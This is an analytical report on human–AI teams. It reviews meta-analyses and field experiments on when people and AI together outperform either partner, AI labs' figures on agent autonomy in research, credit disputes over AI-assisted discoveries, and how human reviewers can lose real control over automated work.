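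Kong and colleagues found that distrust was a bigger problem than correlation neglect. People gave the AI's evidence a little over a quarter of the weight it deserved (*β* ≈ 0.29). At that level of trust, the AI could make them less accurate only if the overlap were above 0.86, and the actual overlap was far lower. The data also ruled out that people ignored the overlap completely, but couldn't show how far they allowed for it. The experiment therefore doesn't test the finding that MIT publicised, because there was very little shared evidence to count twice.

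Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule for settling disagreements between person and AI. It chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the person's confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92 per cent of disagreements, compared with 70 per cent for the real people, and accuracy rose by 2.6 points. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the people, who could also read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning.

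*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence of correlation neglect, from an experiment with professional radiologists. Showing them an AI's predictions didn't improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can correct these errors, it is usually best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, rather than to both together.

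### No fixed rule is always safe

Partners can't solve this problem by comparing their confidence, even if both are calibrated. A partner is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen, so that the answer is "yes" in 80 per cent of the cases where it gives "yes" an 80 per cent chance. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved that any fixed rule for turning two calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no will do worse than the weaker partner alone in some situations, unless the rule essentially always follows the same partner.

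A small invented example with 20 cases shows how this can happen to two equally good partners.

| Cases | Human's chance of "yes" | Machine's chance of "yes" | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| 3 | 80% | 40% | No |
| 3 | 40% | 80% | No |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | Yes |

Both partners are calibrated. The human gives "yes" a probability of 80 per cent in 15 cases, and the answer is "yes" in 12 of them. In the other 5 cases the human gives 40 per cent, and the answer is "yes" in 2. The same is true of the machine. If each answers "yes" whenever its probability is above 50 per cent, each gets 15 of the 20 cases right. But a team that follows the more confident partner gets only 12 right, because that partner is wrong whenever the two disagree. Averaging their probabilities also gets 12 right.

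Someone with a record of past disagreements would know to follow the less confident partner, and would get 18 right. Peng and colleagues conclude that a team can be sure of doing well only if it has this kind of joint record, or if the partners' errors are independent. The trained chess manager had such a record because it learned from the results of Maia's and Leela's disagreements. People may benefit from one too. Berger, Burton and colleagues found tentative signs of higher synergy in experiments where participants saw the right answer after each question (*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, 2026).

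The theorem has one exception. A rule can safely follow one partner by default and let the other override only when certain, because a calibrated partner is never wrong when certain. This makes *f* zero in the earlier condition, so any good override is a gain, however strong the machine is. The programmer at the online shop may write worse code than the agent, but she can still stop it from deleting the invoices if she is certain that the tax office requires them. The guarantee holds only if she is never wrong when she is certain, and it doesn't cover overrides she makes when she is 95 per cent sure.

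## Do human–AI teams beat the better partner in other work?

A person improves on a stronger machine's results only if the good overrides outweigh the bad ones. To find out how often that happens outside chess, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that scored the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers their search found, 74 qualified, and these yielded 370 comparisons.

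The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (team's average score − baseline's average score) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is the typical spread of scores around their average, and *g* includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. For synergy, the baseline is the better partner, and for augmentation it is the human alone. If the better partner averages 80 points and the standard deviation is 10, a *g* of −0.23 means the team averages 77.7.

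On average, human–AI teams showed no synergy, scoring 0.23 standard deviations below the better partner. They did show augmentation, scoring 0.64 standard deviations above the human alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an AI did better than about 74 per cent of people without one.

| Comparisons included | Team against the better partner (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
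| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Tasks of choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Tasks of creating something open-ended | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| AI better than the human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Human better than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |

### Which tasks and which partners

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative tasks suit teams because they combine different kinds of work. A report, for example, may need an insight that the AI lacks as well as pages of routine text that it can supply. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose the final answer. Only 34 of the comparisons involved creating something. These were enough to show that teams did relatively better at creating than at deciding, but too few to establish a gain over the better partner. Only three experiments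 divided a task in advance and gave each part to one partner. Their average effect was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to +0.87, so they don't establish whether dividing the work this way helps or hurts.

The results split much more clearly by whether the human or the AI is the stronger partner. One set of experiments shows this across two tasks with the same interface, pool of participants and AI accuracy. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent.

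We can estimate how often the team chose the right answer when only one partner had it, if we assume that the partners' errors were independent and that the team was right whenever both were right and wrong whenever both were wrong. On these assumptions, exactly one partner was right on about 48 per cent of the hotel reviews. The team chose the right answer on 60 per cent of those, and would have chosen it on 69 per cent by always following the AI. On the birds, the team chose the right answer in 86 per cent of such cases, compared with 61 per cent if it had always followed the human. People who knew birds could apparently tell when the AI had got one wrong, while people who couldn't recognise a fake review had little to go on when judging the AI's opinion of it. Vaccaro and colleagues offer the same explanation as a hypothesis, since the experiments didn't test it directly.

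Two features of AI advice that researchers have studied a great deal, explanations and confidence ratings, made no measurable difference on average.

The −0.23 estimate for synergy held up under the usual checks, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign that journals had favoured one kind of result on synergy. They did find signs of this for augmentation, so the 0.64 may be too high. The synergy comparison also has a small bias against the teams, because the baseline is the better of two measured scores. When two partners are about equally good, the one who scores higher in a particular experiment has often been a little lucky, so the baseline tends to be slightly too high.

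More seriously, the average describes very few actual teams. Almost all the variation between results (I² = 97.7 per cent) came from real differences between experiments rather than chance. A hospital or an office can learn far more from knowing which partner is stronger than from the overall figure.

The AI systems are also old. ChatGPT came out only seven months before the period ended, and about 85 per cent of the comparisons involved choosing from a fixed set of answers. Systems have improved enormously since then, so the AI would now be the stronger partner in many more of these tasks, and teams lost the most when the AI was stronger. But people can also question a modern system about its answer, and hardly any of these experiments allowed that. I don't expect the two changes to cancel out exactly, and we can't tell from the old data which is larger.

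Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it may be worth keeping a person who prevents a few terrible errors, even if that means more ordinary ones. Suppose an AI gets 50 cases in 1,000 wrong and two of those errors are disasters. If an ordinary mistake counts as 1 unit of harm and a disaster as 20, the AI's errors add up to 48 + 40 = 88 units. A team that gets 60 wrong with no disasters causes 60 units of harm, so it is the better choice even though the AI is more accurate.

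### Can people learn when to trust the AI?

Most of these experiments never told participants whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), a team led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, think this made the results look worse than they needed to be. For *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, they went back to the same 74 studies, and two researchers independently coded how each condition treated its participants. The typical participant attended one session, had no practice and answered 30 questions. Only 10 studies told participants the correct answer as they went along.

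Berger and colleagues then compared the studies with and without such feedback by averaging over many statistical models, only some of which assume publication bias.

| | Without feedback (*g*) | With feedback (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to +0.34) |
| Studies where the AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to +0.48) |

In the second row, explanations without feedback were associated with clearly negative synergy, perhaps because people believe a plausible explanation whether or not the answer is right. With feedback, people could have learned which explanations to believe. Where the AI gave no explanations, Berger and colleagues found no evidence that feedback mattered.

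The institute announced the work in October 2026, when it appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The press release, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (idw, 2026), calls the earlier verdict overly pessimistic.

I think this qualifies the first result but doesn't overturn it. Both positive figures in the table have intervals that include zero, so the reanalysis hasn't shown that teams with feedback beat the better partner, though it is fairly likely that they come closer than teams without it. None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so even this comparison is between different studies. Researchers who provide feedback may also pick different tasks, or an AI closer to human ability, and a closer match in ability would raise synergy by itself. More than a third of the comparisons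 with feedback came from one study, which used beer reviews, Amazon reviews and law-school admission questions. Only one of the ten studies involved creating anything.

Berger and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They also report that people visibly learned over time in three datasets that recorded answers in order. The title has become more cautious too, changing its description of human learning from "crucial" in the 2025 preprint to an "understudied but promising lever" in the 2026 version.

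The reanalysis does establish that the average of −0.23 mostly describes people who had just started using an AI and had no way to find out how good it was. Whether that resembles real work depends on the job. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether the forecast was right, while a manager who rejects a job applicant on an AI's advice may never learn whether the advice was good.

### Consultants and a misleading assistant

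Those 370 comparisons all took place in laboratories or online. The best-known study of professionals using AI on realistic tasks is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023). The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7 per cent of the firm's consultants at that level, to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between what an AI can and cannot do. An AI may do one task well and fail at another that looks equally hard to a person.

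Some of the consultants worked on 18 assignments inside the frontier, which involved inventing a product and bringing it to market. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more assignments than those without it and worked 25.1 per cent faster, and graders rated their answers about 40 per cent higher.

The other consultants worked on a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. They had to check figures in a spreadsheet against interviews. According to a summary, Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), 84.5 per cent of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 60.0 and 70.6 per cent of the two groups that had it. On average, access to GPT-4 lowered the chance of a right answer by 19 percentage points.

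The consultants were far better than GPT-4 at this case but still did worse with its help, which doesn't fit well with the rule that teams do well when the human is the stronger partner. Unlike the participants in the bird experiment, each consultant had only one problem to solve, so they couldn't learn from a series of answers that the AI was unreliable. GPT-4 also writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Being better at a task helps people judge an AI's answer only if they work through the task themselves, and some of the consultants may have stopped doing so once they had a convincing draft.

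As in León, the machine never worked alone, so the 40 per cent gain in quality is evidence of augmentation but not of synergy.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues also described two ways consultants worked with the AI. "Centaurs" divided the task, keeping some parts for themselves and giving others to GPT-4. "Cyborgs" went back and forth with it throughout, for instance by starting a sentence and letting it finish. So far, this report has used "centaur" more broadly, to cover both styles. In January 2026, several of the same researchers added a third style in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026). A "self-automator" hands the whole job to the AI. They argue that the three styles have very different consequences for performance and people's skills. That may well be true, but the consultants settled into these styles by themselves, so a difference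 in results could come from the kind of person who adopts each style.

The technology in the experiment is now outdated. The study became widely known as a working paper in September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, but a journal published it only in March 2026, according to Digital Data Design Institute's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026). A current system would probably solve the case that GPT-4 got wrong. The finding that skilled people didn't notice when they had crossed the frontier will last longer.

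### A colleague or an AI at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, a second field experiment led by Dell'Acqua and published in *Organization Science* in June 2026, tested whether an AI can replace a human colleague. In one-day online workshops between May and July 2024, 791 employees of Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, worked on real problems from their own business units. Researchers randomly assigned each person to work alone or in a pair, with or without an AI based on GPT-4. Each pair combined one person from research and development with one from the commercial side, as the company's own early-stage teams do. Expert graders scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them or how.

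| Who wrote the proposal | Quality, in standard deviations above one person alone | Share of proposals in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with the AI did at least as well as two people without it. The AI also seems to have supplied some of the knowledge a second person would have brought. Researchers working alone without the AI proposed technical solutions and commercial staff proposed commercial ones, but with it the two groups' proposals were about equally technical.

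The benefit of the AI is less certain for pairs that already had two kinds of expertise. Pairs with the AI scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than pairs without it, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.24). Adding a second person to someone who already had the AI raised average quality by only 0.02 standard deviations. The second person may have mattered more for outstanding proposals, since pairs with AI reached the top tenth about twice as often as individuals with AI, but this result is also uncertain (*p* = 0.06).

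Each participant or pair first listed five ideas, then chose one to develop. The AI improved the ideas but didn't help people choose among them. Pairs without the AI picked the best of their five ideas about half the time, compared with about 37 per cent for those who had it and 20 per cent for a random pick. The final proposals were still better with the AI, because the second-best idea from a stronger list may beat the best from a weaker one.

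This matters for centaurs in general because a common plan is for the machine to propose and the human to choose. Here people seem to have chosen less well when the machine had proposed the ideas. The paper suggests that they may have understood the AI's ideas less thoroughly than their own, or that the AI's praise for all five may have affected their choice. Simple overconfidence does not explain the result, since people with the AI were 9.2 percentage points less likely than those working alone without it to expect a place in the top tenth.

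Proposals written with the AI were also more than twice as long, at nearly 900 words compared with 380. The length might have impressed the graders, though among people without the AI, longer proposals didn't score higher. Many participants left most of the AI's text as it was, keeping over three-quarters of its sentences.

Like the consultants study, this one had no group that pasted the problem into GPT-4 and submitted the reply, so we don't know how GPT-4 would have scored alone. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has proposed that tests of centaurs should always include an AI-only group. If *f*(*K*, *L*) is the quality of the work when the AI uses *K* tokens (the units of text it processes) and the person spends *L* minutes, the lab wants tests to report *f*(0, *L*) for the human alone, *f*(*K*, 0) for the AI alone and *f*(*K*, *L*) for both, along with the gain from one more minute of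 human time. A manager may care most about that gain. If an employee's second hour with the AI adds almost nothing, the employee could spend it on something else, whether or not the team shows synergy.

### Doctors, GPT-4 and both

A medical trial did test the AI alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 practising doctors five written cases and asked how they would manage each patient. Such questions often have several acceptable answers, so experts drew up a scoring guide for each case. All the doctors could use their normal reference sources, and half, chosen at random, could also use GPT-4.

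Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors without it (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. But they scored 0.9 points lower than GPT-4 alone (confidence interval 9.0 points lower to 7.2 points higher).

GPT-4 improved the doctors' performance, but the trial doesn't establish whether adding a doctor improved on GPT-4 alone. The interval is consistent with the doctors making a useful contribution, having no effect or doing some harm. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern of clear augmentation without evidence of synergy in older systems.

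Written cases probably make the AI look better than it would in a clinic. Someone had already examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and typed them up, which is much of a doctor's work. A fairer trial would start with the patient, but GPT-4 could not take part in that alone. Vaccaro and colleagues had to exclude experiments like this, in which one partner can't attempt the task without the other, though centaurs may be most useful for such tasks.

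### Tasks that need both partners

CentaurEval is a set of programming problems designed to be nearly impossible for either people or language models alone. Paper Notes' *CentaurEval* gives the results for 45 experts and five models. The models alone solved 0.67 per cent of the problems, the experts without AI solved 18.89 per cent, and experts with an AI assistant solved 31.11 per cent.

The team's score is well above either partner's, which looks like strong synergy, but the sample is small and the intervals overlap (12 to 28 per cent for the experts alone, 23 to 41 for the teams). More importantly, the designers selected the problems because AI fails at them. A set chosen because people add nothing would have given the opposite result. The result therefore shows that there are tasks on which a person and an AI do better together, but it doesn't show how common they are.

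Models that solved almost none of the problems alone could still help the experts a great deal. They could evidently write usable code once somebody had worked out what to do.

### Good at the job, poor at helping

*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models that do a task well themselves are also good assistants, using seven tasks taken from real jobs. Each model did every task twice, once by producing the finished work itself and once by writing guidance for a weaker model, which was the same throughout. A panel of language models compared the results in pairs without knowing where they came from, and the researchers repeated the whole experiment ten times.

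On five of the seven tasks, the model that performed best alone was not the one that helped people most. That count might exaggerate the difference because it treats second place the same as last, but the full rankings for working alone and for helping were also only modestly correlated. A company that chooses an assistant for its staff by picking the top model on the usual tests could therefore choose the wrong one.

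Guidance often made the weaker model do worse. On three of the seven tasks, it did better with no guidance than with guidance from any of the other models, and averaged over all seven, only one model's guidance helped. A strong model may recommend an approach that it could carry out but the weaker one can't, like the chess manager that chose moves as if it would play the rest of the game itself. Long instructions might also have distracted the weaker model.

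CentaurBench, by Wongchamcharoen and colleagues, measured how well models instruct another model, not how well they help people. Using a model as the worker makes the test inexpensive to repeat and keeps the worker's ability constant, which no experiment with people can do. But the worker received one piece of text and had to work from that alone. An employee could ask what a step meant, or notice that the advice didn't fit and ignore it. An employee could also trust bad advice because it was well written, as some of the consultants seem to have done. The same assistants might therefore rank in a different order if they were helping people.

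## What do people contribute when AI agents carry out long projects?

Most experiments on human–AI teams use tasks that take minutes or hours. By late 2026, companies were also giving AI agents projects that last for days, in which a person might make only a few decisions. Agents had by then taken over most of the execution, one of the five jobs that make up agency. It is harder to say who does the other four: setting the goal, proposing actions, choosing among them and checking the result. Some of the best evidence comes from AI companies' figures on their own research, although each company counts something different.

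### Unaided work at OpenAI

When OpenAI's staff gave agents research tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, the agents finished an estimated 46 per cent of them without help in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also found that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and some used as much as $23,000, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

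The 46 per cent success rate covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. Suppose a researcher has ten tasks, keeps five because she doubts an agent could do them, and delegates the rest. At that rate, agents would finish two or three of the ten. The improvement since March is also hard to interpret. Researchers may now trust agents with harder tasks, which would make the improvement look too small, or they may have learned which tasks to keep, which would make it look too large.

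A success rate that is useful for one task becomes very low over a long project. Suppose a project consists of eight three-hour tasks in a row, each with an independent 46 per cent chance of success, and nobody steps in after a failure. The agent's chance of finishing is then 0.46⁸, or about 0.2 per cent. Even at 79 per cent per task, it is only about 15 per cent. Real agents can notice a failure and try again, so these figures are too pessimistic. But at the 46 per cent rate, a person could get the project finished by stepping in about four times to repair failures as they happened. Those repairs might take an hour in total, and without them the three days of work could be wasted.

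### Steered code at Google DeepMind

At Google DeepMind, about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute to them, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the lab's October safety report on the model of that name. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on self-improving AI, explains that the lab counted a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a shared repository, as autonomous if it took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. Only 11.9 per cent qualified, leaving 88.1 per cent.

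AI also wrote 91.3 per cent of the lab's code changes. If both percentages refer to the same changes, AI wrote about 79 per cent of them under human direction.

Like any count of decisions, this one doesn't measure how much each decision matters. A change counts as "autonomous" if a programmer writes a two-page specification and later sends one correction, but as steered if the programmer types "yes, go on" three times. The 88 per cent must therefore include some changes that received only trivial approvals, and the other 12 per cent may include changes in which a person did all the framing.

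DeepMind's 12 per cent doesn't contradict OpenAI's 46 per cent, because DeepMind counted all pull requests, whereas OpenAI counted delegated tasks of a certain length. Anthropic uses another measure, and says that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). We can't tell from these figures which company's researchers do the most themselves.

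*Gemini 4 Argon* also found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, which seems odd if AI writes nine-tenths of the code. Huxiu explains it with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If a share *p* of a project's time goes on work that AI makes *k* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of:

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

If writing code takes 20 per cent of the time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.22 times faster. Even if writing code took no time, the project would go 1.25 times faster. Much of the remaining time goes on training runs, which can occupy a data centre for months, and on people deciding what to try next. If people also have to review more code than before, the gain could disappear.

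Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the lab, sounded more optimistic a month later. In an interview published on 29 November, he said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since the lab's code statistics run only to September and things may have changed since then. Research also tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas, so AI might be helping a great deal even if progress is only keeping its usual pace.

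### Finding a new method

Monitoring a training run requires little originality. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test of whether agents can invent a technique for training AI. The agents had to match the improvement from a method that human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. In that method, an AI teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, but the best attempt achieved only 15 per cent of the human method's gain.

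This suggests that when a project needs a new idea, people still often propose it. But the early results cover only one human method, which its inventors presumably published because it worked. Other researchers with the same problem and budget might also have fallen well short of it. A fairer comparison would give the task to several people who hadn't seen the answer either.

In mathematics and cryptography, agents had already done much better than this.

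### Three discoveries

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge. Experts had reviewed it for two years without finding a fatal weakness. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Each bit of key strength doubles an attacker's work, so halving 128 bits to 64 would cut the work from about 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. This took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

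OpenAI's project was much larger. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on the Millennium Prize problem that asks whether a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They proved that it can, because the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. OpenAI published the proof in September 2026, and Live Science covered it in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

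The same month, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists have adapted for editing genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reported that nobody yet knew what the system does.

| | HAWK attack | Navier–Stokes proof | Enzyme system |
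|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem? | Probably people at Anthropic | Mathematicians posed it, and OpenAI took it up | Probably people at Anthropic |
| Who supplied the method? | Claude, with an unknown contribution from the researcher | Disputed | Disputed |
| Who ran the search? | Claude | About 10,000 agents | About 950 agents |
| Who checked the result? | HAWK's designers evidently accepted it | A proof-checking program | The function still needs laboratory work |

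The agents ran all three searches, but the results were checked in very different ways. This difference may explain why agents can succeed at an enormous mathematics project yet often fail at an afternoon's programming. If 1,000 agents independently attempt the eight-step project, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of success, there is about an 87 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. On average, two attempts will be right and 998 wrong. A proof checker can pick out the right ones without human help, but if a person has to read every attempt, the extra agents may only create more work.

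People still have to check that the statement given to a proof checker matches the problem they meant to solve. The checker only establishes that a proof is valid for that statement, even if the statement is easier than the intended problem. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result counts because the official problem allows a smooth outside force, but somebody had to compare the formal statement with the official one.

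### Who deserves the credit?

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes proof. He says the company adopted its method after hearing about unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the announcement, and OpenAI says his prompts could not have influenced its model. Live Science and KDnuggets's *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026) reported both sides.

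Someone can hear about work without seeing it, so parts of both accounts could be true. Learning that a particular approach looks promising can help a researcher a great deal, even without any details. But experts who work on the same famous problem often arrive at the same approach independently.

In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, written with a lot of help from AI, that a flow can break down without any outside force. Terence Tao described it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). The proof makes it more believable that they already had something valuable in September, but it doesn't show that OpenAI used what they had.

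The enzyme dispute began with Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. He told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

Anthropic had already said that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them, according to the *New York Times* article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If so, the Copenhagen team's conversations didn't reach the agents through training or through the biology team. But this doesn't address Mestre's own explanation, because biologists can guide a search using knowledge from any source.

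A scientist had earlier had a similar question about Co-Scientist, Google's research agent. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* says that an insight from the agent would have saved his team years, and that there were "no peeks". In such cases, outsiders have little evidence beyond the company's word.

### Why guidance leaves so little trace

Suppose a biologist hears at a conference that there is something odd next to one family of genes. She adds one line to the agents' instructions, telling them to start there. The agents then do 20,000 hours of work, and the company truthfully announces that the agents found a new enzyme system. The log contains her line but not the conversation that prompted it. It also can't show how long the agents would have taken without the hint, or whether they would have found the system at all.

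The amount of work makes such a line hard to find. If all of OpenAI's agents ran for the full 88 hours, they ran for 880,000 hours in total, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. People can also guide a project by deciding which results to keep. A company that runs twenty searches and announces the one that succeeded has made an important choice that the log of the successful search won't record. If a model picked up an idea in training, its proof won't show where the idea came from.

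A useful record would therefore begin before the agents start work. It would include the exact instructions with their dates, every abandoned run, the documents and databases the agents opened, the model version and the date its training data ended. Each person who steered the project would also write down why they chose the problem and what related unpublished work they knew about. A company could keep this record private and give an outside body only a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. In a later dispute, an investigator could open the files and use the fingerprints to confirm that nobody had changed them.

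With such a record, somebody could also rerun the search several times with the biologist's line and several times without it. If the agents found the enzyme system in eight runs out of ten with the line and in none without it, she would deserve much of the credit. If they found it equally often either way, she contributed little beyond choosing the project. The test would need a version of the model trained on data that doesn't include the discovery. Rerunning a project as large as OpenAI's would also be very expensive, though a smaller rerun might still be informative.

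### The queue for testing

When agents produce more ideas, people have more to test. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and the UK for *AI in Science*. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, likewise notes that AI helps less in the laboratory.

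Science can speed up even while its backlog of untested ideas grows. Suppose a laboratory has ten new ideas a week and can test eight, so its backlog grows by two. AI then doubles the number of ideas to 20 and, by saving time elsewhere, raises the number of tests to ten. The laboratory now tests 25 per cent more ideas, although its backlog grows five times as fast.

The scientists in this laboratory used to test most of their ideas but now have to reject half. Choosing what to test has become a larger part of their work, and they may not be very good at it. At Procter & Gamble, people with AI picked the best of their five ideas less often than people without it. The survey relies on scientists' own estimates of time saved and backlog, so it doesn't show whether they now test better ideas.

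The enzyme system is also in this queue. Agents found it in 21 hours, but people may spend months in a laboratory working out what it does.

### A passing stage or a move upward?

Licklider expected the partnership between people and computers to end when computers became good enough, and in chess it largely has. The same may be happening in research. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents finish unaided doubled in seven months, and the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If so, the people who still steer 88 per cent of DeepMind's code changes are doing work that later models will be able to do without them.

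Others think people will move to more senior work. Schillings (2026), in *Research to Reality with Google DeepMind*, describes a shift from writing code to specifying and verifying it, and to designing whole systems. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI generated 25 per cent of Google's new code in October 2024 and now generates 75 per cent, which human developers review. However, a reviewer may not control much of what she approves. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, expect future intelligence to come from networks of many agents and people, which someone will have to organise and govern.

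People's move to higher-level work may not be permanent. In chess, programs eventually took over even the job of choosing which engine to trust. Nothing in the evidence suggests that agents can't also learn to specify and verify software. The work might also need far fewer people at each stage, as in the attack on HAWK, which needed only one researcher.

But research, unlike chess, has no rules that define its goal. The programmer at the online shop is accountable to the shop for its data policy, so she decides whether "delete" means erasing a customer's data. A better agent might predict her answer almost perfectly, and she could then let it guess most of the time, but the shop would still have the authority to change the policy. People may therefore keep the job of setting goals even after machines get better at suggesting them. The same reasoning doesn't apply to writing code or monitoring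 a training run.

Who checks the work seems likely to depend on the subject. Programs already verify proofs and can run tests on code. Checking a new enzyme takes an experiment, and checking a new product means finding out whether customers want it. Agents may eventually run many of the experiments too, but for now people's skill matters most in these real-world checks.

The two views differ on how often people will need to steer if agents soon finish nearly every afternoon-long task unaided. If the human role is moving upward, researchers will start handing over month-long projects and will steer those about as often as they now steer shorter ones, so a figure like DeepMind's 88 per cent might hardly change. If the centaur is a passing stage, people will need to steer less on projects of every length, including the longest. OpenAI's doubling at two to four hours is consistent with both views,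 so the figures to watch are those for projects that last weeks.

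## When does the human stop being in charge?

Companies will probably keep asking somebody to approve the results of AI agents' work, even if people rarely steer the agents in future. But a person can have the right to decide without being able to. Suppose the online shop's agent can't release anything until the programmer clicks "approve". She has formal authority over every release. To control what the shop releases, she also needs time to examine the work, the knowledge to judge it, and the power to stop or change it.

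Someone who reviews an AI agent's software releases can lose the time, knowledge or power to control them while the rules stay the same. She runs out of time if forty releases arrive in an hour. She lacks the knowledge if the agent writes in a programming language she never learned, and the power if her manager overrules her whenever she holds up a release. The levels of automation describe who has to press the button, so they would put her at the same level in every case.

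### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) explained how automation can take away an operator's time and knowledge. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, who also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

An operator usually takes over from a machine when something has already gone wrong, so taking over demands more skill than normal work. But an operator who has spent months watching the machine has had little practice. When moving a process to a new setting, they overshoot and correct, whereas a practised operator gets there smoothly with few actions. They also can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsiness.

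The operator also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator doesn't have that time in an emergency. A programmer whose agent gets stuck at action 1,500 is in a similar position, but unlike a pilot, who has to keep flying the plane, she can usually leave the code alone while she reads.

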